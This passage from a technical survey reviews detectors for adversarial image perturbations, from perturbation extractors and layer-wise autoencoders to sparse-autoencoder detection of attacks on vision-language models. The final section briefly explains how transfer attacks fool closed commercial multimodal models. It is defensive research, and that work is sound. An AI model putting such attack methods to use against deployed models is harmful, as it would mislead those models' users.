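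Results for single attacks were less consistent than the totals. The score for DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet fell from 93.8% without the image-classification loss to 75.3% with all four losses, while the scores for both Carlini–Wagner attacks rose. All three attacks seek small perturbations, and the classifier seems to have made fewer errors on the Carlini–Wagner attacks by making more on DeepFool.

### Training on the true perturbation

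Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, trained a U-Net to output the perturbation directly. Its target is the true δ for an attacked image and zero for a clean one, so unlike the basic extractor of Guo and colleagues, it also learns to handle clean images. The loss combines the mean squared error with a term that rewards correct classification by the victim model after the extracted perturbation is subtracted from the image. A separate classifier then takes the extracted perturbation as input. Dong and colleagues call the method "model-free" because it doesn't need the victim model after training, though the training loss uses it.

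Their experiments suggest that the extracted pattern depends much more on the attack than on the victim model. On CIFAR-10, they trained the system on Carlini–Wagner images from one network and tested it on images from that network and two others. It distinguished these attacks from clean images at least 99.9% of the time for all three networks. On PGD and DeepFool images, its accuracy was 50%, which is chance.

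Dong and colleagues then trained the classifier to tell PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool apart. They report confusion matrices for different pairs of training and test networks but no overall accuracy, so the method can't be ranked against the others. Subtracting the estimated perturbations repaired many images. With MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, accuracy was 66.7% on the original images, 5.7% after the attacks and 53.8% after the subtraction.

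### Checking that the estimate still works as an attack

If an estimated perturbation is accurate, adding it to the clean image should fool the victim model in the same way as the original attack. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, which DARPA's programme supported, builds this idea into both training and testing. From the output D(x′) of its denoiser, the method forms a second image,

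x + (x′ − D(x′))

which is the true clean image plus the estimated perturbation. The loss combines the pixel error with two further terms. One rewards D(x′) for getting the clean image's prediction from a fixed VGG19, and the other rewards the second image for getting the attacked image's prediction. The training images are also cropped, padded and spliced together, as long as this leaves VGG19's decisions unchanged.

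The test covered FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on five victim models:

| Training | Pixel error | Clean label restored | Attack's label reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel loss only | 9.3 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Pixel loss and clean prediction | 19.2 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Class-discriminative denoising (all terms) | 13.0 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

As with Liao and colleagues' denoisers, the version with the smallest pixel error restored the fewest labels. The full method, class-discriminative denoising, did well on both kinds of label, but with somewhat lower pixel accuracy. When an adversarially trained ResNet50 replaced VGG19 as the guiding network, the pixel error improved but the share of restored labels fell to 57.9%.

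Restoring the correct label is weak evidence on its own that a method has found the perturbation. In an appendix, *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* tests a simple alternative, attacking the image again with PGD to push it toward the correct label. In one setting this restored 96.2% of labels, but it increased the distance from the original images from 20.6 to 27.6, and the implied perturbation reproduced the attack's label only 6.2% of the time. On the same images, class-discriminative denoising restored fewer correct labels (83.2%), but it reduced the distance to 11.7 and reproduced the attack's label 97.4% of the time.

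These figures measure agreement between predictions, not accuracy at identifying an attack. In the work's comparison of logits from different attacks, FGSM attacks on different victim models closely resembled one another. This is consistent with the pair-count system's difficulty in distinguishing FGSM attacks on VGG16 from those on ResNet50.

### A larger set of attacks

Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, widened the problem to 13 attacks. Their Adversarial Identification Dataset contains more than 180,000 ImageNet photographs altered by attacks computed on three victim models (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and Inception v3). It covers gradient-based attacks such as FGSM and DeepFool, universal perturbations, and attacks that use only the model's decisions, including plain noise, blur and reduced contrast.

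The extractor by Ambati and colleagues has two streams. Convolutional layers pick up local patterns, while attention layers, as in a vision transformer, relate distant patches of the image. The two streams produce a "rectified" image, which is subtracted from the input to give what they call the attack's signature. They first use a squared loss to train the extractor to match the true perturbation. Then they train it together with a DenseNet121, which takes the signature and the attacked image and identifies the attack.

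The full system was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 73.2% for a DenseNet121 that received only the attacked image. The gap was much smaller for naming the attack's family, at 84.7% against 84.2%. Blur, noise and contrast changes were almost always recognised, which raises the average. Most mistakes were among DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini–Wagner, which all produce faint perturbations tailored to the image.

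Two other results cast doubt on the name "signature". In the first, skipping the initial training on true perturbations lowered accuracy only from 80.1% to 79.2%. If the second stage of training uses only the attack labels, as described, then about six of the seven points gained came from the extra layers and the subtraction, without any training on true perturbations. Guo and colleagues' study lacked this control.

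The other is the quality of the rectified images. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, averaged 31.55 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 6.7 brightness levels out of 255. An attack limited to 6 levels changes the image less than that, so its signature would usually contain more lost image detail than perturbation. Consistent with this, Ambati and colleagues observed that the signatures tend to show the outline of the photographed object. The average includes heavy distortions such as blur, so the error on faint attacks could be smaller.

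The system transferred fairly well between victim models. When trained on attacks against ResNet50, it scored 75.4% on further attacks against ResNet50, 73.6% on attacks against DenseNet121 and 69.8% on attacks against Inception v3.

### Which comparisons are fair

Reported accuracies for identifying an attack range from 80% to almost 100%, but most of that variation comes from differences between the tests. The table compares each result with the same study's result without an extractor. For Guo and colleagues, the comparison is with their multi-task network with only the extractor removed.

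| Study | Extractor's output | Classes | Without extractor | With extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, ImageNet | Feature-level perturbation | 3 attacks | 99.61% | 99.78% |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Clean image | 5 attacks, clean | 57.5% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | Clean image | 5 attacks, clean | 59.4% | 85.5% |
| Ambati and colleagues, ImageNet | Clean image | 13 attacks | 73.2% | 80.1% |

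The feature-map extractor has a clear lead in the last column, but Guo and colleagues' system already reached 99.61% without it, on three attacks that were mostly strong enough to see. Ambati and colleagues tested limits from 1/255 to 16/255, and their accuracy on FGSM rose from 74.9% at 2/255 to 94.5% at 16/255, so attack strength alone can change the result by about 20 points.

Comparing the gains is fairer because each study tested the same images with and without its extractor. The extractor removed 86% and 64% of the errors in Souri and colleagues' two tests, 26% in Ambati and colleagues', and 44% in Guo and colleagues', though the last figure is based on only about ten images. But a gain also depends on how good the baseline was. Souri and colleagues started with a classifier that could barely recognise a clean image, while Guo and colleagues started with one that left very few errors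 to correct. The gains therefore don't show whether an extractor works better on pixels or on feature maps.

The 45,000 images used for class-discriminative denoising would be the best data for the direct comparison of pixels and feature maps proposed earlier. The dataset uses ImageNet photographs and the same three attacks and five victim models as Guo and colleagues, but its perturbations are fainter. ε starts at 1/255 and stays below 20/255 for FGSM and 40/255 for PGD, and κ runs from 1 to 20.

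### Inferring the attacker instead of the attack

All these systems choose from a list of known attacks, including the hierarchical one that Sun and colleagues published in 2025. SHERLOC, the 2026 framework by Choi and colleagues, has no such list. It looks for the combination of the attacker's assumed model K, capabilities C and goal O whose best attacks lie closest to the observed ones:

minimise Σᵢ ‖δᵢ − δ*(xᵢ; K, C, O)‖

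Here δᵢ is the observed perturbation of input xᵢ, and δ* is the perturbation that such an attacker would choose. The method is an optimisation, although its full name mentions "statistical hypothesis evaluation". Every step solves the attacker's problem again for each observed input.

Different attackers can produce identical attacks, so an answer about the attacker may fit the evidence and still be wrong. Choi and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. For linear models, the score for recovering the attacker's capabilities fell from 1.00 in two dimensions to 0.07 in sixteen, even though they gave the method part of the answer.

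A defender can benefit from an inaccurate inference about the attacker. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attacker and compared them with models trained to resist the true one. On pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, the inferred model K scored only about 0.1 for accuracy, where 1 is exact. Training against the inferred attacker still gave 95–97% of the improvement gained by training against the true one. That improvement was modest, at 0.065 in the probability given to the correct class. If this carries over to image classifiers, a defender might gain more from predicting the attacker's next perturbation than from identifying the attack tool.

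SHERLOC has been tested only on linear and polynomial models with at most a few dozen inputs, so it isn't yet clear whether it carries over to other models. It also needs the clean version of every attacked input. An extractor could estimate this, but Choi and colleagues used the true clean inputs, so they didn't test how much error in the estimated perturbations the method could tolerate.

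## How can an autoencoder that has seen only clean data detect an attack?

The extractors in the last two sections need attacked images for training. An autoencoder trained only on clean data doesn't, because poor reconstruction is the sign of an attack. Wójcik and colleagues trained their layer-wise autoencoders without attack examples, but the detector that used them worked much better when its final stage was trained with some.

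### One autoencoder per layer

Wójcik and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet-34 and a 100-layer DenseNet. They trained each on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They placed an autoencoder at the end of each block of layers. Each encoder has three convolutional layers and a final layer that outputs a code of 64 numbers, and the decoder mirrors it.

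These are Wasserstein autoencoders, which are trained to reduce the reconstruction error and to push the codes of clean data toward a chosen distribution, typically a bell curve around zero. Each autoencoder gives two measurements of a feature map z. The reconstruction error, ‖z − D(E(z))‖², serves as the distance from normal data. The code length, ‖E(z)‖, estimates how unusual the map's position is within the normal region.

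Suppose that normal data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, mostly within two units of zero, and that the autoencoder keeps only the horizontal coordinate as its code. The point (0.5, 3) has an ordinary code, but its squared reconstruction error is 9 because it lies off the axis. The point (6, 0) has no reconstruction error, but its code is unusually large. Moving from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) changes neither the reconstruction error nor the magnitude of the code, even if the two points belong to different classes.

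### Away from normal data or along it

Wójcik and colleagues expected a stronger attack to move feature maps mainly away from the normal region instead of along it. They also expected this departure to be clearer in hidden layers than in the image.

To test the first, they raised the attack's limit from zero to twice its usual value and plotted the two measurements. The points moved mostly toward higher reconstruction error, most clearly in layers 34 and 99 of the DenseNet. For a detector without attack examples, reconstruction error alone beat code length in 27 of 30 combinations of network, dataset and attack. For DeepFool on ResNet with CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 83.2% for reconstruction error, 46.2% for code length and 78.2% for the two together. PGD on ResNet was an exception, where code length reached 76.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.0% for reconstruction error.

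However, code length is a poor measure of movement along the normal region. If the codes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 64 dimensions, nearly all have a length close to 8, but two unrelated codes are typically about 11 apart. An attack could therefore move a feature map from a typical position for cats to a typical position for dogs while hardly changing the code length. In the experiments, reconstruction error was a better sign of an attack than code length, but attacks may still move feature maps a long way within the normal region.

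The main evidence for the second hypothesis is that FGSM stood out in an early layer and most other attacks in the last ones. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a simple attack quickly pushes the feature maps out of the normal region, whereas DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD keep them inside it for several layers.

That pattern relates hidden layers only to one another. *Detect Adversarial Examples by Using Feature Autoencoder* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also compares feature maps with the image itself. On CIFAR-10, its feature-map detector was better than a pixel-based one at detecting FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA (which changes a few pixels strongly). *Feature autoencoder for detecting adversarial examples* (Ye and Liu, 2022) describes a detector of this kind that needs no attack examples for training and was more accurate than conventional autoencoder detectors on MNIST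 and CIFAR-10.

### With and without attack examples

The measurements from all layers go to a final classifier, which Wójcik and colleagues trained in two ways. The first used labelled attacks of the kind being tested. They trained a support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, on 10% of the test data and evaluated it on the rest. In the second, they trained an isolation forest on clean training images only. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the others.

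In both settings, the unattacked test images included some with random noise that the network still classified correctly, so a detector scored lower if it mistook noise for an attack. The attackers did not take the detector into account.

The table shows the AUROC for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class, adjusting for how much those features normally vary. Odds-testing adds noise to the input and checks how the features and class scores change.

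| Attack | Autoencoders, attack examples | Mahalanobis, attack examples | Autoencoders, clean data only | Odds-testing, clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.00% | 99.94% | 78.38% | 45.23% |
| BIM | 99.99% | 99.78% | 97.51% | 69.01% |
| PGD | 99.61% | 97.79% | 94.20% | 97.93% |
| DeepFool | 91.36% | 83.41% | 65.31% | 58.30% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.75% | 87.31% | 68.15% | 61.29% |

The gap between AUROCs of 97.75% and 68.15% on Carlini–Wagner can mean an even larger gap in the share of attacks caught. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of clean images, a detector with an AUROC of 97.75% would catch about 88% of the attacks, while one with 68.15% would catch about 16%.

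The two settings also give the final classifier different inputs. The support vector machine used the full codes, while the isolation forest used only the reconstruction error and code length from each layer. When Wójcik and colleagues trained the support vector machine on the same two numbers per layer, its accuracy was still 94.34%. The full codes therefore account for about 3 of the 30 points, and most of the rest probably comes from the labelled attacks. Even examples of a different attack helped a great deal, with a support vector machine trained on full codes from FGSM images reaching 92.44% on Carlini–Wagner.

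A likely reason is that a detector can learn from attack examples which departures from normal indicate an attack. An isolation forest trained only on clean data lacks that information, so it can only flag whatever is unusual. It did worst on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which minimize the size of the perturbation, with an AUROC between 62% and 78% on the two CIFAR datasets and between 84% and 90% on SVHN. Wójcik and colleagues also found that PGD attacks on ResNet were easier to detect when they used more steps, so a stronger attack isn't necessarily harder for such a detector to catch.

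With attack examples, the autoencoders beat the Mahalanobis method in 26 of 30 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on ResNet, and three involved DeepFool. The autoencoders lost by the most on CIFAR-100, where they reached 77.98% and the Mahalanobis method 85.26%. Using two numbers per layer instead of the full codes raised their score to 85.00%, almost a tie. With the full codes, the support vector machine probably overfitted, because it had 64 numbers from every layer and few training examples.

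Without attack examples, the autoencoders beat odds-testing on every attack except PGD, where they lost on all six combinations of network and dataset.

### Checking the features against the image

An autoencoder that checks one layer at a time may miss an attack that gives the image features typical of the wrong class. A detector can avoid this by comparing an earlier and a later stage of the same computation, since the earlier stage may still contain information about the original class.

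*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) compares a classifier's deep features with the input image. It uses the classifier's feature-extracting layers as the encoder and adds a decoder that rebuilds the image from their output. If a perturbation gives a handwritten 3 the features of an 8, the decoder should produce an image closer to an 8, which won't match the input.

Liu and colleagues subtract the rebuilt image from the input and pass the difference to a second, smaller autoencoder, which they trained on the differences that clean images produce. Its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The second autoencoder can respond to the pattern of the difference as well as its size, which helps when the size alone is ambiguous.

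An image counts as an attack if its score exceeds a threshold based on the clean scores. The published formula is

threshold = mean + z · σ/n

where σ is the standard deviation, n is the number of training images, and z is 3 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10. With tens of thousands of images, σ/n is almost zero, so this threshold would flag roughly half of all clean images. Liu and colleagues report false-alarm rates of only 0.16% and 3.49%. These are close to the 0.13% and 2.3% of a bell curve that lie more than three and two standard deviations above the mean, so the division by n is probably a misprint.

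On MNIST, the detector caught every FGSM image at every strength tested. On CIFAR-10, it caught all of them at most strengths but missed some of the weakest attacks. A weak perturbation can push an image across a nearby class boundary without changing the features much, and the decoder then reconstructs nearly the right image.

DAFAR has a second step for such cases. When the system doesn't flag an image, it classifies the rebuilt image instead of the original, because rebuilding may disrupt a fragile perturbation. On an equal mix of clean CIFAR-10 images and PGD attacks, the two steps together were close to 100% accurate at every attack strength. The system discards the images it flags, so this figure presumably counts a correctly flagged attack as a success.

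Liu and colleagues trained the decoder and classifier together, minimising the sum of the classification loss and the image's reconstruction error, although they describe the decoder as a plug-in that leaves the classifier unmodified. Joint training didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy on MNIST, which was 99.24%, compared with 99.14% without the decoder. But it favoured features that keep enough detail to reconstruct the image. A classifier trained only to assign labels may discard that detail, so the results might not carry over to an existing network.

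### Predicting earlier layers from the last one

Recovery Testing, by Yun and colleagues, makes a similar comparison without changing the classifier. Using only clean images, they train a small fully connected network for each layer in a chosen range to predict that layer's feature map from the classifier's last one. The last feature map serves as the code, and each small network is a decoder.

For a new image, the error at a layer is the squared distance between its actual feature map and the predicted one. The score multiplies two quantities:

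score = concentration of the errors × log(average error)

To measure concentration, Yun and colleagues apply the softmax function, which turns the errors into positive shares that add up to 1. They then subtract the entropy of these shares from the maximum possible entropy. The result is zero when every layer has the same error and highest when one layer has almost all of the total. This term reflects their "few large shifts" hypothesis.

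Some invented errors for four layers show how the score behaves:

| Errors | Concentration | Log of average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100, 100, 100, 110 | 1.38 | 4.63 | 6.41 |

An attack that raised every error equally would leave the score at zero. In the last row, one error is only 10% larger than the others, yet the concentration is almost at its maximum of 1.39, because softmax depends on the absolute differences between errors. The concentration term is therefore nearly constant when errors are large, and the score mostly measures their size. That may explain why removing the size term lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 10 points, while removing the concentration term lowered it by only 1.

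Yun and colleagues also proved a condition under which an attack must increase a layer's error. Let r be the largest error (as a distance) that the decoder makes on clean images. Let a be the distance that the attack moves the actual feature map, and b the distance that it moves the prediction. The error is certain to rise if

a > b + 2r

The same argument works with a and b exchanged, so an attack is sure to leave a trace when it moves one much further than the other. It can go undetected if the earlier feature map moves just as predicted from the last one.

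No layer comes after the final class scores to predict them from, so Yun and colleagues add Logit-layer Testing. It applies image transformations tuned to keep clean predictions stable, and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the features. The table gives the AUROC of both tests and of BEYOND, a detector that uses a large, separately trained network to compare altered copies of an image. The classifiers were ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. Square Attack changes random squares of the image, using only the classifier's scores.

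| Dataset and attack | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 99.93% | 97.50% | 98.89% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 96.89% | 98.61% | 99.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 99.99% | 97.08% | 99.20% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.99% | 99.60% | 99.16% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 85.38% | 97.47% | 99.27% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 94.31% | 96.18% | 97.59% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 99.99% | 97.89% | 96.26% |
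| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 92.18% | 94.06% | 95.46% |

Yun and colleagues combine the two tests by converting each score to its position among clean scores, putting both on a bell-curve scale and adding the squares. The combined score reached an AUROC of 95.95% on Square Attack, higher than Recovery Testing alone but lower than Logit-layer Testing alone. On ImageNet it reached 97.60% for FGSM but only 91.19% for Carlini–Wagner, lower than either test alone.

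On CIFAR-100, Recovery Testing's average over three attacks ranged from 95.7% to 99.4% across four networks. The combined score was better on two of these networks and slightly worse on the other two. The method also worked on a vision transformer, but less well than on most convolutional networks. The combined score for PGD was 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% on CIFAR-100.

Yun and colleagues list a limit of 8/255 and 50 steps for the Carlini–Wagner attack, whereas the original version searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Their attacks may well have been larger and easier to detect, so the near-perfect result on CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that Recovery Testing has solved the problem that Wójcik and colleagues' clean-only detector had.

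The main results give the combined score an AUROC of 99.99% against AutoAttack, which also needs caution because the rates published for a separate test imply an AUROC of at most about 96%. In that test, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images caught 88.9% of AutoAttack images, and one that flagged half of the clean images caught only 93.9%. Both tests used the same classifier and dataset, and apparently the same perturbation limit, so something else must differ between them.

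### Feature maps altered in transit

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) considers a camera or other small device that computes a network's first layers and sends the feature map to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker on the connection replaces the feature map before it reaches the server, without changing the image.

The attacker first collects feature maps and trains a variational autoencoder on them. The encoder of such an autoencoder outputs a bell curve of possible codes instead of a single code. The attacker then encodes an intercepted map as z, mixes it with a different code t, and decodes the result:

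new code = (1 − ν) · z + ν · t

A larger ν makes the attack stronger, but much of the damage comes from the attacker's autoencoder. With ν set to zero, the attacker only compressed and rebuilt the feature map, and the attack still succeeded 83% of the time at layer 3 of AlexNet and 77% at layer 12 of VGG19. These changes are much cruder than a computed perturbation, and part of the detector's task is to recognise the output of another autoencoder.

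The server has its own variational autoencoder, trained on feature maps from a period without attacks. It measures the reconstruction error and how far the code has shifted from its normal position. This works well on a clean connection but poorly on a noisy one. In a preliminary test, noise raised the false-alarm rate of a simple version from 0.4% to 30.1%. But even noise that Yousefi and Debroy class as severe lowered VGG19's accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the detector was reacting to disturbances that hardly affected the classifier.

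The noise in Yousefi and Debroy's model comes in bursts that change a few values by a large amount. If 100 values each have a reconstruction error of about 0.1, the total squared error is about 1. Raising one value's error to 10 increases the total to about 101 but hardly changes the median error. Yousefi and Debroy therefore add two measurements, the median error and the median distance of the errors from that median, which stay stable unless a large share of the values change. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the four measurements that ordinary feature maps produce.

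The table shows the AUROC with and without the two extra measurements, for severe noise and an attack strength of 0.8:

| Network and layer | With noise measurements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 12 | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| VGG19, 18 | 99.4% | 66.2% |
| VGG19, 20 | 55.5% | 31.4% |
| AlexNet, 3 | 95.3% | 53.4% |
| AlexNet, 8 | 91.8% | 61.6% |
| AlexNet, 10 | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| MobileNet, 20 | 81.9% | 54.2% |
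| MobileNet, 40 | 98.1% | 91.8% |
| MobileNet, 50 | 92.6% | 92.8% |

Yousefi and Debroy conclude that forged feature maps are harder to detect at deeper layers because they resemble normal ones more closely. The sharp drop on VGG19 and the low result at AlexNet's layer 10 support this, but MobileNet shows no such decline.

So on VGG19 and AlexNet, depth has the opposite effect from the one Wójcik and colleagues found for most attacks. The attacks they studied start in the pixels, so the perturbation can grow before it reaches a deep layer. Here the attacker directly alters the feature map that the server checks, so no layers amplify the change first.

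### Running costs and false alarms

All these detectors add computation to every classification. Wójcik and colleagues report that their shallow encoders together take less time than one pass through the classifier, while odds-testing in its original form needs 256 passes. The reported time for the encoders leaves out the decoders, which the clean-only version needs to compute its reconstruction error. A support vector machine that uses the codes needs only the encoders.

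DAFAR's decoder has about half as many parameters as the classifier, and the decoder and second autoencoder together have about as many as the classifier. Liu and colleagues estimate that the full system lengthens the data's path by one and a half times the length of the classifier.

For ResNet-110, the main version of Yun and colleagues' combined detector has 1.49 times as many parameters as the classifier, compared with 11.9 times for BEYOND. A much smaller version, whose decoders have hidden layers of only four units, has 0.04 times the classifier's parameters. On CIFAR-100 with PGD, it reached an AUROC of 99.63%, against 99.84% for the largest version. Such narrow decoders can hardly predict a feature map in detail, so a rough prediction seems to be enough on this network. On MobileNet, however, shrinking the hidden layers from 64 units to four lowered the AUROC from 97.4% to 89.3%.

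Yousefi and Debroy's detector takes 6.5 to 47 milliseconds per feature map on a server with a graphics processor, and the largest maps take longest. It needs a separate autoencoder for each network and each layer at which the device hands the computation over to the server.

False alarms can be a bigger problem than computation if the images change after training. Yun and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and it flagged 5.6% of new ones. The same threshold flagged 78.8% of images after pixelation and 35.0% after they added Gaussian noise. Changes in brightness and contrast made little difference.

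Resetting the threshold using images with the same alteration returned the rates to between 4.5% and 5.4%. An operator would therefore need new clean data whenever the camera, image processing or surroundings change substantially, and would have to make sure none of it came from an attacker.

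## Do sparse autoencoders find attacks inside vision-language models?

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about images. Its vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into tokens, and a small projection network converts the tokens into vectors that the language model can take as input. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for these models. Like the detectors in the last section, SAEgis uses autoencoders trained only to reconstruct their input. But it looks for attacks in the autoencoders' code, because the reconstruction error turned out to be almost useless for detecting them.

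A sparse autoencoder usually has a code much larger than its input, with only a few entries active at a time. It rebuilds a token's vector h as

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

where zⱼ is the activation of code entry j, dⱼ is a direction learned for that entry and b is a constant. Most of the zⱼ are zero.

This design fits a hypothesis called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if few features occur in any one input. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also slightly activates others. An attacker can add up these small effects. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.2 raises the target by 1. Such an attack should activate an unusual combination of features, which a sparse code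 might reveal.

### How SAEgis works

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained sparse autoencoders at the first and eleventh blocks of the vision encoder and at the end of the projection network. Each autoencoder has 32,768 code entries, 64 of which are active at a time. Training them requires no attacked images.

The next stage needs a few. Wang and colleagues ranked the code entries by how much more they responded to attacked images than to clean ones, and kept the top 256. Call this set S. For a new image with T tokens, the score is the average number of these entries that are active:

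score = (1/T) Σₜ (number of entries j in S with zₜⱼ > 0)

Every token has 64 active entries whether or not the image is attacked, so an attack can only change which entries are active. If clean images used all entries equally often, an average token would activate 64 × 256/32,768 = 0.5 of the 256 selected entries.

Wang and colleagues used only clean images to set the alarm threshold, choosing it so that about 2% of a separate clean set would exceed it. One version of SAEgis uses only the projection layer, and another combines all three positions.

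### The attacks

The three attacks in the tests come from research on fooling commercial models whose inner workings are hidden. The attacker computes the perturbation on open models, mostly versions of CLIP, and relies on it to transfer to the commercial model. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested SSA-CWA on Google's Bard by moving an image's features as far as possible from those of the original. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), instead moves them toward those of a second photograph, the target. At each step it crops a random part of the attacked image, enlarges it and moves its features closer to the target's. FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), also matches the features of individual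 regions.

Many such images don't fool Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When Jia and colleagues tested all three attacks on it with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the model's description matched the target photograph for 52.4% of FOA-Attack images, 38.6% of M-Attack images and 0.9% of SSA-CWA images. These figures may understate the harm, because they count an attack as failed if it ruined the description without making it match the target. Still, a detector that catches nearly every attacked image is probably recognising many perturbations that had little effect on the model.

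### Results on familiar and new data

Wang and colleagues tested SAEgis on photographs from the NIPS 2017 contest, images from the LLaVA dataset and medical images, using 100 clean and 100 attacked images for each combination of dataset and attack. They compared it with a baseline that uses the model's ordinary hidden states and with *PIP* (2024). PIP gives the model an irrelevant question, such as whether the picture contains a clock, and classifies the resulting attention pattern with a support vector machine.

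The table gives average F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged images that are attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks that are flagged, as 2PR/(P + R). A detector that flagged every image would score 66.7% on these balanced sets. The last column averages the six published results for detectors trained only on SSA-CWA.

| Detector | Same data and attack | New data | New attack |
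|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, one layer | 93.0% | 75.1% | 50.8% |
| Hidden states, combined layers | 98.0% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| PIP | 95.0% | 79.4% | 89.3% |
| SAEgis, projection layer | 93.7% | 88.4% | 56.0% |
| SAEgis, combined layers | 97.3% | 94.4% | 97.2% |

On familiar data and attacks, the sparse code offered no clear advantage. The combined hidden-state baseline did slightly better on average, and on medical images both that baseline and PIP beat the combined SAEgis for all three attacks.

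SAEgis did much better when the source of the images changed. Wang and colleagues took detectors built on each of the other two datasets and tested them on medical images, then did the reverse. With three attacks, that made twelve tests. The combined SAEgis beat the combined baseline in nine. The baseline won the other three, in which detectors built on contest photographs were tested on medical images.

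The share of clean images each detector flagged can be calculated from the published precision and recall. Over the twelve tests, the combined baseline caught 99.9% of attacks but wrongly flagged about 47% of clean images. SAEgis caught 96.2% of attacks and flagged about 8% of clean images, four times the intended rate. It did worst in the FOA-Attack test that moved from medical images to contest photographs, where it flagged 22 of the 100 clean images.

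PIP caught only 70.4% of attacks, but it flagged exactly two clean images in each of its 27 tests, including those on familiar data. The number of flagged clean images would normally vary if the threshold had been set on separate images. PIP's threshold may have been tuned to the clean test images, which would make its false-alarm rate look steadier than it would be in practice.

Much of SAEgis's lead over the hidden-state baseline thus comes from where the threshold falls. Resetting the threshold with clean images from the new source, as Yun and colleagues did for altered photographs, might narrow the gap. SAEgis has the same weakness to a lesser degree. When its projection-layer version was moved from LLaVA to medical images, the entries selected with SSA-CWA were active more often on clean medical images, and it wrongly flagged 41 of them. With entries selected using M-Attack, the counts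 of active entries fell instead, and it missed 34 attacks.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of attacked images used to select the entries. With 10 attacked and 800 clean medical images, detection at the projection layer reached an F1 of about 80% on contest photographs. That is a useful result from so few attacked images, but it is only about 13 points higher than flagging every image would score.

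### Results on new attacks

At the projection layer, entries selected with SSA-CWA worked poorly on the other attacks. On contest photographs, they detected 35% of M-Attack images, compared with 95% for entries selected with M-Attack itself. The scores of clean and attacked images overlapped too much for a different threshold to solve this.

The first vision block caught 91% of the same attacks. Its F1 averaged 94.2% over all six tests, against 56.0% for the projection layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to fine textures and edges, which different attacks disturb in similar ways, while later layers reflect broader changes in content that depend on the attack. The selected entries support this. In the first block, many of the 256 entries chosen for SSA-CWA were also chosen for the other two attacks, but the overlap shrank with depth. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which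 work similarly, shared most of their entries throughout.

A layer that performs badly alone can still improve the combined detector. On medical images attacked with M-Attack, the eleventh vision block caught 56% of attacks and the projection layer caught 30%, but together they caught 88%. Flagging every image that either layer flagged alone would have caught at most 86%, so the combination apparently also caught images that fell just short of both thresholds.

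The hidden-state baseline gained as much from combining layers as SAEgis did. It matched or beat the combined SAEgis in five of the six new-attack tests and trailed by 0.1 points in the sixth. The good results on new attacks therefore come from using several layers, while the sparse code mainly helps with new data.

### Why reconstruction error stayed the same

Wójcik and colleagues found that reconstruction error was the better of their two attack signals when the detector was trained only on clean data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, the error barely differed between clean and attacked images. One likely reason is that a large sparse code can reconstruct attacked features well.

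In the earlier two-dimensional example, an autoencoder that kept only the horizontal coordinate rebuilt the point (0.5, 3) with a squared error of 9. Suppose a sparse autoencoder can use only one entry at a time but has an entry for each axis, because a few clean images lie along the vertical axis. It picks the vertical entry and rebuilds the point as (0, 3), with a squared error of 0.25. The attack now shows up as an active entry that clean images rarely use.

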